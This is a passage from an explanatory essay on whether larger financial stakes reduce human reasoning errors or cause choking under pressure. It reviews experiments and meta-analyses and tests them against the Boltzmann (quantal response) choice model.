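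The questions came from four well-known lines of research on mistakes in reasoning. One concerned base rates, or how common something is before any test or clue. Students read that 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, 80% of women with breast cancer get a positive mammogram, and 9.6% of women without it do too. They then estimated the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

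Among 10,000 women, 100 would have cancer, and 80 of them would test positive. About 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer would also test positive, so about 80 of 1,030 positive results, or 7.8%, would come from women with cancer. People usually give a much higher figure, and some answer 80%, which ignores how rare the disease is. Rereading the question doesn't help much unless the reader thinks to compare the 80 with the 950. Enke and colleagues also used an easier version that gave these numbers as counts of women, with a diagram.

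The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people first think of 10, which would make the bat 110 and the total 120.

In the Wason task, students saw four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown, and had to check the claim that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. They needed to turn over the 8 and the brown card, because only an even number paired with brown would break the rule. People often turn over the green card, which can't break it. A version with a more familiar setting asked which customers in a bar to check for underage drinking.

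The last task tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Students used their phone number and year of birth to generate a number near either 20 or 80. They then said whether sunlight takes more or fewer minutes than that to reach Jupiter, and estimated the time.

| Task | Seconds per question, $1.30 bonus | Seconds per question, $130 bonus | Correct, $1.30 bonus | Change with $130 bonus (points) | Upper limit on improvement (points) |
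|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 213 | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, as percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, as counts | 369 | 560 | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Wason task, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Wason task, familiar | 106 | 135 | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

*Time and accuracy in the experiment by Enke and colleagues. The last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.*

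Students spent about 40% longer on each question when offered the larger bonus, but only their Cognitive Reflection Test scores showed a statistically significant improvement. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from roughly 40% to 90%. In the anchoring task, being given a number near 80 instead of 20 raised students' estimates by about 30 with either bonus.

An effect can be real without being statistically significant, so the confidence intervals matter. For the two abstract problems, they rule out an improvement of more than 3 or 4 points, so Enke and colleagues have good evidence that the bonus barely helped. They have much weaker evidence of this for the familiar versions. When students saw base rates as counts, the gain was 7.5 points, not far below the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and the true effect could be as large as 18 points. The bonus may well have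 reduced mistakes somewhat wherever students could make sense of the problem.

Students probably didn't doubt the offer or forget it. The laboratory forbids deception, two-thirds of students later recalled the exact bonus, and students would have had little reason to work longer for money they didn't expect. The comparison between the two bonuses is sound, because the researchers assigned them at random. Comparisons with the unpaid questions are less reliable, because students always answered those first.

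Among students offered the same bonus, those who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. The larger bonus added 72 seconds on average, which at that rate would raise their chances by little more than one point. This probably understates the value of thinking, since students may have taken longer because they were stuck. But Enke and colleagues conclude that solving these problems depends on finding the right way to look at them, and that more effort doesn't easily lead people to it.

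They also see the results as evidence against theories that explain such mistakes as a sensible way to save mental effort, including some versions of rational inattention. The students thought more when the stakes rose, as those theories predict, but the extra thinking mostly failed to make them more accurate.

The students' confidence helps to explain why. They rated their confidence in their answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test at 6.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7, although most of those answers were wrong. The larger bonus barely changed their confidence. Someone who is sure that the ball costs 10 shillings will give that answer for $130 just as they would for $1.30. The Boltzmann model allows for this if values reflect what people believe. But an observer who saw a student stake a month's income on that answer would be wrong to infer that the student must have a good reason.

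Before publishing, Enke and colleagues asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students to forecast the results. Each forecaster saw how students had performed without a bonus, and the most accurate forecaster won $100. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25%, and the large one to improve it by another 25%. If 20% of students solved a task without a bonus, that would mean 25% solving it with the small bonus and about 31% with the large one. More than half of the forecasts fell outside the 95% confidence interval for the actual result, and nine in ten of those were too high. The forecasters correctly predicted that many students would still make mistakes with the large bonus.

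### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Researchers have since pooled hundreds of experiments on payment, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. If a publisher starts paying a proofreader by the page, the proofreader may work longer hours (effort) and check more pages (output). Neither shows whether they miss fewer misprints per page (accuracy). If they check 12 pages an hour instead of 10 and still miss one misprint in five, their output has risen by 20% but their error rate hasn't changed. The Boltzmann model makes a prediction about the error rate.

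Payment raises output in many kinds of work. In *Do Women Respond Less to Performance Pay?*, Bandiera, Fischer and colleagues combined 17 experiments with 8,791 participants. They found that stronger incentives raised performance by 0.36 standard deviations on average, with almost no difference between women and men. That is enough to move a typical worker from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. But people already know how to do many of the tasks, such as picking fruit, stuffing envelopes and moving sliders on a screen. The exams and IQ tests in the sample come closer to measuring accuracy, but the average combines them with the other tasks.

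A larger review suggests that payment does improve quality. Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, examined 146 studies of individual and team incentives. Individual payments improved performance by 0.32 standard deviations overall, with an effect of 0.39 on quality and 0.28 on quantity. The effect was smaller for less complex tasks. These results are evidence against the view that payment makes people do more without making them do better. An earlier review by Jenkins and colleagues (1998) found only a weak effect on quality, but it included just six studies that measured quality, compared with 41 that measured quantity.

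Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, reached a far more negative conclusion from 1,568 estimates in 44 economics studies. They put the estimates on a common scale using partial correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely payment and performance go together after allowing for other factors. The average was 0.046. They then corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to report results that are large enough to be statistically significant. In a small study, only a big estimate can reach that threshold, so publication bias makes imprecise studies report larger effects. The simplest version of their correction fits the line

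$$r = r_0 + \gamma \cdot SE$$

where $r$ is an estimate, $SE$ is its standard error, and γ measures the bias. A perfectly precise study would have a standard error of zero, so $r_0$ is the effect it should find. Most of their methods put this at about 0.02. If half the people in an experiment receive payment, a correlation of 0.02 corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.04 standard deviations, about a ninth of what Bandiera and colleagues found. Laboratory experiments did better, with a correlation of 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.14.

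Cala and colleagues point out that none of the reviews in psychology, including Garbers and Konradt's, corrected for publication bias, so the figure of 0.39 for quality is probably too high, though we can't tell by how much without redoing the analysis. But the near-zero result from economics is weak evidence about mistakes. Over a quarter of the estimates concern charitable behaviour, such as giving blood, where declining the money is not a mistake. Another third concern school grades, which depend on months of teaching and study as well as on care in the exam. Only 147 of the 1,568 estimates come from work.

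Reviews of the Cognitive Reflection Test are more useful here because every question on the test has a right answer. Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, found no effect of payment across 118 studies with 44,558 participants. But comparing studies that paid with studies that didn't can mislead if the studies also differed in other ways. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, pooled experiments that compared paid and unpaid people directly, and found that payment improved scores by 0.21 standard deviations. Their reanalysis of most of the earlier data found that the size of the payment also mattered. Enke and colleagues found a similar gain, about 0.20 standard deviations, when they raised the bonus a hundredfold. So payment seems to reduce mistakes on this test, but most mistakes remain.

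### Whether experiments need to pay people

Economics journals have generally refused to publish experiments that don't pay people for their decisions, on the grounds that unpaid people don't try. Uri Gneezy, one of the researchers behind the Nairobi experiment, disputes this rule in *Experimental methods* (2026). He argues that it rests on two assumptions, either of which can be false: that more money produces more effort, and that more effort produces better performance.

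A small payment can reduce effort. In an experiment that Gneezy ran with Aldo Rustichini in 2000, people paid a small amount for answering IQ questions did worse than people paid nothing, while a larger payment worked better than a small one. This may be because a token payment suggests that the task is unimportant. If so, performance can fall as the stakes rise from zero and then recover, which a model with a fixed β does not allow.

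Explaining the payment can also confuse people. Economists sometimes use complicated payment rules to reward people for honestly reporting how likely they think something is. Danz and co-authors (2022) tested one such rule with people who knew the true probability, so that the researchers could recognise a false report. When the researchers explained the incentives in detail, over 40% of reports were false. More people told the truth when the researchers left the numbers out of the explanation.

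Very large payments can make people choke under pressure, and some departures from standard theory become more common as stakes rise. Gneezy and co-authors found this for the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles. Camerer and Hogarth, like Thaler, knew of no replicated departure from rationality that higher stakes alone had removed. Gneezy offers a partial counterexample from Charness and co-authors (2010), who found that with modest payments, far fewer people judged two things together to be more likely than one of them alone than in the original research. Gneezy still thinks that experimenters should normally pay participants, but wants journals to accept unpaid experiments when there is a good reason for them.

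### The reply that people lacked the method

Economists who expect high stakes to reduce mistakes can answer that the Nairobi experiment used problems on which money was unusually unlikely to help. Enke and colleagues looked for tasks with a right answer, short instructions and a long record of research. Problems of this kind become famous because most people get them wrong even when they are paying attention, so a larger reward may do little to improve their answers, even if it would reduce mistakes on other problems.

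The improvements were larger on the Cognitive Reflection Test and the familiar versions than on the abstract ones, as one would expect if money helps people who are already close to the answer. In the games experiment by Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, a larger prize also helped people avoid dominated options, which they could detect by comparing payoffs. Camerer and Hogarth concede that experiments hold skills fixed, and so may understate what incentives do outside the laboratory when people have time to take a class, ask for advice or practise before an important decision.

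But a missing method can't be the whole explanation. Anyone at university can add 10 and 110 and see that the bat and ball would cost too much, yet about half of the answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test were wrong with $130 at stake. The students who answered wrongly were too sure of their answers to check them, and they would probably have been too sure to ask for advice.

The reply also narrows the general claim that people will get it right if the stakes are large enough. The claim now covers only people who already know how to solve the problem, or who realise that they don't and can find out. That is very close to Camerer and Hogarth's position. It means that no single β can describe how a person responds to stakes across different problems, since a hundredfold increase in payment can leave the error rate unchanged on one problem and reduce it on another. For example, someone choosing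 between a mortgage with a low rate and a high fee and one with a high rate and no fee needs to know how to compare costs over time. Doubling the loan makes the wrong choice more expensive, but a borrower who can't make the comparison still won't be able to, though they may be more willing to pay an adviser who can.

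## The view that very high stakes make people perform worse

Lack of skill can explain why a larger prize doesn't help people, but not why it would make them perform worse. Yet a pianist who plays a piece perfectly at home may stumble over it in the final of a competition. Psychologists call this choking, which means performing below one's usual level because the outcome matters so much. They think moderate stakes improve performance but very high stakes reduce it again, so a graph of performance against stakes would look like an inverted U.

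### Why people might choke

One explanation is that high stakes cause too much arousal, the state of alertness in which the heart beats faster and the muscles tense. People should perform best at moderate arousal, since a drowsy driver reacts too slowly and a panicking driver reacts too hastily.

Psychologists usually trace this idea to *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (Yerkes and Dodson, 1908), which reports an experiment on how punishment affects learning in mice. Yerkes and Dodson trained 40 mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, giving them an electric shock if they started into the black box. Each mouse took ten tests every morning until it had gone three days without a mistake. The strength of the shock and the difference in brightness between the boxes varied among the mice.

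When the boxes were moderately easy to tell apart, mice learned fastest with a medium shock of about 300 units, after 80 tests on average. When the boxes looked very similar, a weaker shock of 195 units worked best. When they looked very different, learning generally got faster as the shock got stronger, up to the maximum of 420 units. The inverted U appeared only in the harder versions, and in the hardest one Yerkes and Dodson tested just two mice at each strength. They also measured how quickly animals learned to avoid a punishment, not how well they did something they already knew. Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson*, traces how later researchers and textbooks recast this finding about shocks and habits. If over-arousal causes choking in people, they should choke at lower arousal on hard tasks than on easy ones, and make impulsive mistakes such as starting too early.

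Another explanation is that worries about the outcome distract people by taking up working memory, the limited store in which they hold information while they use it. If so, pressure should harm performance on tasks that rely on working memory, such as mental arithmetic. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr found in 2005 that pressure lowered scores on demanding arithmetic problems, but only among people with large working memories, who normally did better on them.

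Pressure may also make people think about movements they normally make automatically. Someone walking downstairs rarely thinks about where each foot goes, and may trip if they start to. Roy Baumeister proposed this explanation in 1984, after finding that people did worse at a game of dexterity under pressure. If he is right, practised movements should get worse, and people should become slower and more careful. In 2001 Beilock and Carr taught people to putt golf balls. Some practised in front of a video camera, which got them used to paying attention to their movements. They didn't choke later, while those who had practised normally did. *Performance Under Pressure in Sport*, a 2026 position statement from Exercise and Sports Science Australia, still divides theories about attention and choking into distraction and self-focus.

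### Large prizes in rural India

In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2005), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether money alone could make people choke. They published the final version in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009.

Their largest experiment, in 2002, involved 87 residents of a rural town in India, who had 5.6 years of schooling on average. Each person was randomly assigned a maximum prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game and played six games. A very good score earned the full prize, a good score half, and anything lower nothing. The largest prize was worth about $8, but the average person in rural India spent 495 rupees a month, so someone offered that prize could earn nearly five months' spending by doing very well in all six games.

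| Game | Up to 4 rupees | Up to 40 rupees | Up to 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting nine quarter circles into a frame | 27% | 38% | 5% |
| Repeating a sequence of coloured lights | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| Recalling the last three digits of a list | 54% | 55% | 40% |
| Steering a ball through a tilting maze | 43% | 27% | 16% |
| Throwing balls at a target | 18% | 32% | 22% |
| Moving two rods to roll a ball into a hole | 23% | 22% | 10% |
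| Average | 35% | 37% | 20% |

*Average earnings as a share of the maximum possible, in the Indian experiment by Ariely and colleagues.*

People offered the largest prize earned a much smaller share of their possible winnings than people offered less. They reached the very good level in only 6% of games, compared with 22% for the middle prize and 26% for the smallest. In the packing puzzle, a quarter of those playing for 4 rupees and a third of those playing for 40 finished within two minutes, but nobody playing for 400 did.

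Ariely and colleagues expected large prizes to harm movement and creativity but not concentration. They thought motivation would narrow people's attention. This makes it harder to see an unusual solution, as in Glucksberg's candle problem, but might help people concentrate. But people also did worse at games that involved remembering lights and digits. The researchers suggest that the largest prize may have caused too much arousal even for those games.

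The results varied more between games than the averages imply. The largest prize significantly reduced earnings in three of the six games, compared with the two smaller prizes together. In the throwing game, people earned a larger share of the maximum when playing for 400 rupees than for 4. The cut-off scores also exaggerate some of the differences. In the digit game, the share of people with a very good score fell from 43% with the smallest prize to 21% with the largest, but the average number of correct answers fell only from 4.9 to 4.6 out of 14.

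The experiment also found only half of an inverted U, since performance fell at the largest prize but had not risen between the 4-rupee and 40-rupee prizes. Ariely and colleagues think the smallest prize may already have been enough for people to perform their best.

### Students at MIT and Chicago

The second experiment tested whether large prizes harm performance more on thinking tasks than on physical ones. Twenty-four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did two four-minute tasks. In one they alternated between two keys as fast as they could, and in the other they searched grids of 12 numbers for the two that added up to 10. After practising without pay, every student did both tasks for up to $30 per task and again for up to $300 per task. Students who missed a minimum score earned nothing.

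The larger prize improved key-pressing but made students worse at adding. Their share of the possible earnings on the adding task fell significantly, while the drop in the number who reached the minimum score narrowly missed statistical significance. The improvement in key-pressing shows that the students wanted the money and tried harder to get it, so they did worse at adding despite being more motivated.

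A third experiment raised the stakes with an audience instead of more money. At the University of Chicago, 39 students unscrambled anagrams in sets of three, with a minute for each set. They solved an average of 1.16 anagrams per set in private and 0.67 when the rest of the group watched. Each correct answer earned 33 cents in both cases, so the experiment is evidence that an audience can harm performance, but not that a larger prize can.

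Ariely and colleagues say that higher incentives made people do worse in eight of the nine tasks, including the anagrams and the throwing game. They also described the Indian experiment to 60 other people and asked them to predict the results of two of the games. These people expected larger prizes to improve performance.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Indian experiment, which is a serious gap because only about 29 people played for each prize. In the closest comparison, Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income and found no significant drop in accuracy on any task. One possible reason for the difference is that the Nairobi students could respond to a larger bonus by thinking for longer, while extra time does little to help someone remember three digits, as players in the Indian experiment had to.

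### Fear of losing the prize

People may choke because they start to think of the prize as something they already have and could lose. Chib, De Martino and colleagues (2012) developed this idea in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Paradoxical Performance for Monetary Incentives*, after scanning the brains of 18 people during a difficult movement task. Participants had two seconds to guide a virtual weight on a spring to a target. They practised 500 times, and the next day played for prizes between $0 and $100. The researchers adjusted the size of the target so that each person would normally succeed 80% of the time on the easy version and 60% on the hard one.

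Performance on the hard version improved as the prize grew and then got worse, a pattern that did not appear on the easy version. When people saw a larger prize, activity rose in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain that responds to rewards. During the movement, a larger prize lowered activity there, and people with the steepest declines tended to do worst at $100.

Chib and colleagues then measured loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing money more than one enjoys gaining the same amount. They offered people coin flips with different possible wins and losses. Among 32 people, including 20 new participants who had not been scanned, those who were more loss-averse choked more on the hard task, with a correlation of 0.53. The least loss-averse of the 20 kept improving as the prize rose.

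The stakes were smaller than they looked, because the researchers paid participants for only one of their 300 attempts, picked at random. Failing on a $100 attempt cost 33 cents on average. Participants may have reacted more to the number on the screen than to the amount they expected to earn.

Later work by some of the same researchers makes loss aversion a less convincing explanation. Dunne, Chib and colleagues (2018), in *Reappraisal of incentives ameliorates choking under pressure*, found that loss aversion did not significantly predict who choked. People also choked less when asked to think of the prize as money they would lose if they failed. If fear of loss causes choking, this should have made it worse. A speculative explanation is that people no longer had to switch from seeing the money as a gain to seeing it as a possible loss.

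An experiment by Dean Mobbs and co-authors points towards over-arousal instead. *Choking under pressure*, a review by Yu (2015), describes the experiment, in which people chased prey in a game like Pac-Man. They caught prey worth £5 less often than prey worth 50p. Those who made more errors for the larger prize had more activity in the midbrain, which the review interprets as a sign of excessive motivation.

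### Monkeys and jackpots

Animals can choke under pressure too, and researchers can record their brain activity in much finer detail. Smoulder, Pavlovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios*, trained three rhesus monkeys to move a cursor quickly to a small target and hold it there. Before each reach, the colour or shape of a cue showed the size of the reward. The jackpot was ten times the medium reward and was available in 5% of attempts.

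The monkeys' success rates rose by 8 to 25 percentage points from the small reward to the large one, then fell by 10 to 25 points for the jackpot. They choked in 24 of 25 sessions, so practice did not stop the choking. They seemed to fail largely because they were too careful. As the reward grew, they covered less of the distance in their first quick movement and spent longer homing in on the target. They more often stopped short or ran out of time on jackpot attempts, whereas they more often overshot for small rewards. This fits the theory that pressure makes animals attend too closely to their movements. However, the monkeys also started too early more often for jackpots, which fits over-arousal.

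Smoulder and colleagues also tested one monkey to see whether the jackpot's size or its rarity caused the drop in success. Success fell by about 14 points for the usual rare jackpot. It fell by only 4 or 5 points for a jackpot that came up as often as other rewards, and by about as much for a rare reward of ordinary size. Neither of these smaller drops was statistically significant. If people respond the same way, large stakes that they face every day may do little harm to their performance.

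For *A neural basis of choking under pressure* (2024), Smoulder, Marino and colleagues recorded 459 neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that prepares and controls movement, in three monkeys, one of which had taken part in the earlier experiment. The neurons' response to the expected reward kept increasing up to the jackpot, so the monkeys had not lost interest. But the patterns of activity that prepared reaches in different directions became more distinct as rewards rose from small to large, then less distinct for the jackpot. Reaches that fell short tended to follow poorer preparation.

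In two of the three monkeys, brain activity varied less from one attempt to the next as the reward rose, even for jackpots, so pressure did not simply make the brain noisier. Smoulder and colleagues think their results fit excessive self-monitoring best, but say they cannot settle which psychological theory is right.

### Recent experiments on people

Some recent work suggests that high stakes make people hasty rather than cautious. Dundon, Rizor and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive valence differentially engages open- and closed-loop basal ganglia circuits*, had 68 people make quick, precise movements with a joystick. Most attempts offered 20 cents, but one in ten offered a jackpot of $1.60. People started moving slightly sooner for the jackpot, after 440 milliseconds instead of 460, but they also made more false starts, mostly early in the experiment. They did not make more false starts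 when they stood to lose $1.60 instead of winning it.

Findings on choking conflict partly because most experiments compare only two levels of pressure, which is too few to reveal a curve. *An experimental paradigm to manipulate physiological arousal using consecutive successes* (2025) points out that some studies find that performance rises and then falls as the money increases (an inverted U), while others do not. If performance peaks at a prize of £50, an experimenter who compares £5 with £50 will find that more money helps, and one who compares £50 with £500 will find that it harms performance.

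Laboratory pressure is also usually mild. In one part of *Pressure in the spotlight* (2026), the researchers told people that they and an invented partner could each win a €10 voucher if they improved their score. *Fragile streak goals elicit multimodal pressure responses and late-stage performance decline* (2026) describes a way to create stronger pressure without large payments. People try to succeed ten times in a row, so a miss wastes more effort as the streak grows. Their heart rates climbed faster and faster during the streak, and their performance declined towards the end.

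### Why an inverted U contradicts the Boltzmann model

No fixed value of β can produce an inverted U in the Boltzmann model, however many options there are. Suppose every payoff rises by a factor $s$. The logarithm of the chance of picking the best option then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{ds}\ln P(\text{best}) = \beta\,\bigl(v_{\text{best}} - \bar{v}\bigr)$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average value of what the person picks, before scaling. The best option can't be worth less than this average, so if β is above zero the chance of picking it never falls as payoffs rise.

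An analyst can fit an inverted U only by letting β fall faster than the stakes rise. If people choose the better of two options 88% of the time when the gap between them is £10 but only 73% of the time when it is £100, the stakes have risen tenfold and β must have fallen twentyfold, from 0.2 per pound to 0.01.

Even a changing β may not describe choking well. A lower β makes choices more random, so an observer who used it to explain the monkeys' extra failures would expect more overshooting as well as more stopping short. But most of those failures came from stopping short.

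### Do people choke when choosing between options?

Most of this evidence concerns failed actions, whereas the Boltzmann model describes choices. The Indian players did not choose between success and failure. If they had, the model would predict success more than half the time for any β above zero, because success paid more. They reached the very good level in at most 26% of games.

The model makes more sense if the options are different ways of acting, each worth the prize multiplied by its chance of success. For example, a careful throw might hit the target 60% of the time and a fast throw 40%. If pressure lowers these chances to 45% and 30%, the careful throw is still the better option. Someone could therefore choose it every time, as the model predicts, and still miss more often under pressure.

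In a separate task, Smoulder and colleagues let the monkeys choose between two targets with different rewards, which allows a direct comparison between choosing and acting. The monkeys always chose the jackpot over the usual smaller rewards, even though the jackpot cue made them worse at reaching. But this choice was easy, so the result is weak evidence about difficult choices. The monkeys' excessive caution when reaching may also count as a bad choice, if they could have moved faster and decided not to.

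People are more likely to choke when a choice depends on abilities that pressure harms. *Under pressure*, a 2023 review of high-stakes decisions in humans and other species, predicts that the effects will be clearest in coordinated movement and working memory. Someone who has to compare two loans in their head while a salesman waits is doing much the same thing as the MIT students who added numbers under a time limit. Someone choosing a pension can write the figures down, take a week to decide and ask for advice, so the distraction theory gives less reason to expect choking.

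Yerkes and Dodson had mice choose between two boxes, and strong shocks slowed the mice's learning when the boxes were hard to tell apart. But the mice were still finding out which box was safe, so the results are weak evidence about people who already know what each option pays. Experiments that offered people very large prizes have mostly rewarded skill or correct answers, not picking the better of two known payoffs.

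## Does multiplying every payoff reduce mistakes?

In the Boltzmann model, multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on choices as multiplying the gap between the options by ten. Experimenters can test this by multiplying all the payoffs in a decision and changing nothing else.

Suppose someone has to pick the more valuable of two boxes of old books, one worth $22 and the other $20. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1 per dollar, they pick the wrong box 12% of the time. If the boxes are worth $220 and $200, they pick the wrong one about once in 500 million choices. But people may judge by ratios instead. The better box is worth 10% more in both cases, so the two choices would then be equally hard, and the person would pick the wrong box 12% of the time in both.

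### Payoffs multiplied by four

In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) ran this test with 96 students at the California Institute of Technology, using versions of the game matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. One, called the seeker here, wins if the choices match, and the other, the hider, wins if they differ.

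In Game A, the seeker wins 90 cents for two heads and 10 cents for two tails, while the hider wins 10 cents for a mismatch. Game B multiplies the hider's payoffs by four, and Game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four. Game D is the same as Game A, except that the seeker wins 40 cents for two heads. The students played in groups of 12 with randomly changing partners, and each group played two of the games. The table averages the results that *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) lists for each group.

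| Game | Seeker's prize for two heads | Seeker's prize for two tails | Hider's prize for a mismatch | Seekers choosing heads | Hiders choosing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.90 | $0.10 | $0.10 | 64% | 77% |
| B | $0.90 | $0.10 | $0.40 | 63% | 76% |
| C | $3.60 | $0.40 | $0.40 | 59% | 75% |
| D | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.10 | 55% | 68% |

*Payoffs and average choices in the experiment by McKelvey and colleagues.*

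Games A, B and C have the same Nash equilibrium, in which hiders choose tails 90% of the time and seekers choose heads half the time. Quantal response equilibrium predicts that behaviour will still differ between the games, because players with more at stake exploit each other's habits more reliably. McKelvey and colleagues tested four predicted effects of larger payoffs, and none was statistically significant.

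Behaviour shifted slightly in the predicted direction. With the λ that fits Game A best, the model predicts that seekers will choose heads 69% of the time in Game A and 55% in Game C. The observed rates were 64% and 59%, so the drop was about a third of the predicted size.

The amounts seekers lost by choosing tails show more clearly that the extra money did little to reduce mistakes. Given how hiders behaved in Game A, heads earned a seeker about 20 cents a round on average and tails about 8 cents, yet seekers chose tails 36% of the time. In Game C, choosing tails cost them 62 cents a round instead of 13, and they chose it 41% of the time. With a fixed β, someone who makes a 13-cent mistake 36% of the time should make a 62-cent mistake only about 5% of the time.

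The students took some account of the payoffs. In Game D, where only the prize for two heads changed, seekers' and hiders' choices each differed from those in Game A by about nine percentage points. This suggests that changing the relative payoffs affected them more than changing the scale. But only two groups played Game D, and seekers chose heads 46% of the time in one and 64% in the other.

### How fast sensitivity falls as payoffs rise

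McKelvey and colleagues also estimated λ, the economists' name for β, separately for each game. λ was 5.38 per 10 cents in Game A and 1.97 in Game C. It would have stayed at 5.38 if the students had been equally sensitive to each cent in both games, and fallen to a quarter of that, or 1.35, if only relative payoffs had mattered.

The result lies between these two predictions, much closer to scale invariance. Suppose that when payoffs rise by a factor $s$, λ falls by a factor $s^a$. An exponent $a$ of 0 means that λ is fixed, and an exponent of 1 means that choices are scale invariant. From Game A to Game C,

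$$a = \frac{\ln(5.38/1.97)}{\ln 4} \approx 0.72$$

This exponent is my rough calculation from McKelvey and colleagues' two estimates, and they do not report it themselves. It implies that larger payoffs reduce mistakes, but slowly. Someone who chooses the worse of two options 27% of the time would still choose it 13% of the time if the payoffs were ten times larger. If β stayed fixed, they would hardly ever choose it. In the online games experiment by Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, people did make fewer mistakes at a larger scale. When the prize became worth forty times as much, β per dollar fell to about a twenty-fifth of its earlier value, which implies an exponent of nearly 0.9.

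The 0.72 figure is shaky because the model fitted the students' behaviour poorly. With λ at 5.38, the model predicts that hiders in Game A would choose tails 88% of the time, but they chose it only 77% of the time. The model also uses a single λ for both roles, yet the seekers' choices in Game A, taken as individual decisions, imply a λ roughly a tenth as large as the hiders' choices do.

A rival model with a constant error rate gave steadier estimates across payoff scales. In this model, players follow the Nash equilibrium a fixed share of the time and otherwise choose at random. The best-fitting share of random play was 35% in Game A, 36% in Game B and 39% in Game C. But the model can't explain why seekers chose heads about 60% of the time in all three games, because both equilibrium play and random choice would produce heads half the time.

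### Why a good fit in one game proves little

Quantal response equilibrium often fits the results of a single game very well. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that some version of the theory can fit any behaviour in any one game, so a good fit to one game is weak evidence for the theory.

The proof relies on the random disturbances that the theory adds to the value of each option. Suppose one option is worth £1 less than another, and the disturbance adds £1.50 to its value nine times out of ten and subtracts £13.50 the rest of the time. The disturbance averages zero, as the theory requires, but the person picks the worse option 90% of the time. A researcher who can choose the disturbances freely can produce any other error rate in the same way.

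The logit version is stricter because it gives every option an independent disturbance from the same distribution, which implies that people pick better options more often than worse ones. But if a researcher estimates a new λ for every game, the model can fit whether or not higher payoffs reduce mistakes. If people make as many mistakes for $40 as for $10, the estimated λ for the $40 game is a quarter of that for the $10 game, and the model fits both equally well.

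Haile and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that the disturbances stay the same when comparing games, which they call invariance. The theory then makes predictions that could be wrong. For example, it predicts that people won't choose an option less often if it becomes more attractive relative to all the others.

The theory has a mixed record on this kind of test. In 1999 Monica Capra and co-authors found that one set of disturbances could explain how behaviour changed with the payoffs in the traveller's dilemma game. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested the assumption in auctions and rejected it. In 2004 Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted behaviour poorly across games, and suggested that the disturbances vary with the scale of the payoffs.

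Perhaps the disturbances should grow with the stakes. A person valuing a house may be wrong by thousands of pounds, while a person valuing a bicycle is wrong by tens. Haile and colleagues think it isn't obvious whether they should. But they point out that quantal response equilibrium appeals to economists partly because it predicts that mistakes are rarer when they cost more. That prediction no longer follows if the disturbances grow in proportion to the payoffs.

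Some experimenters avoid the problem when they design their games. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) describes rescaling the payoffs of several games so that people can expect to earn similar amounts in each, partly because estimates of λ could not otherwise be compared across games.

### Whether a fixed β could still be right

A defender of the Boltzmann model can argue that each person has a fixed β but that β varies between people. Suppose half of a group have a β of 0.1 and half have a β of 5. With a gap of 1 between two options, the careless half choose wrongly 48% of the time and the careful half less than 1%, for an average of 24%. If payoffs rise fourfold, the careless half still choose wrongly 40% of the time, and the careful half were already making almost no mistakes, so the average only falls to 20%. A researcher who fitted one β to the whole group at the original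 payoffs would have expected it to fall to 1%.

McKelvey and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind, and a version of the model in which λ varies between people fitted their results significantly better. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, later found that people differed significantly in responsiveness in a new set of games.

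Goeree and colleagues explain the same results with risk aversion. They assume that the value of a prize of $x$ is $x^{1-r}$, where a higher $r$ means more risk aversion, and estimate $r$ at 0.43. A prize of 90 cents is then worth about 3.5 times as much as a prize of 10 cents, instead of nine times as much. For a seeker who values money this way, heads and tails are equally good when hiders choose tails 78% of the time. Hiders in Game B chose tails 76% of the time, so the two options were almost equally good for seekers. They remained so when Game C multiplied both of the seekers' prizes by four, so seekers had little reason to change.

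This explanation makes the seekers' choices look less like mistakes. It also lets one λ describe all four games. The estimates of risk aversion are nearly identical in two other sets of matching-pennies experiments, at 0.42 and 0.44, but the error parameter (the inverse of λ) differs fifteenfold across the three sets. Goeree and colleagues suspect that this is due to differences in payoff scale, participants and procedures.

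Even with risk aversion, choices depend on the scale of the payoffs. When $r$ is 0.43, multiplying every prize by ten multiplies its value by 3.7, so a fixed λ predicts a large drop in mistakes when one option is clearly better.

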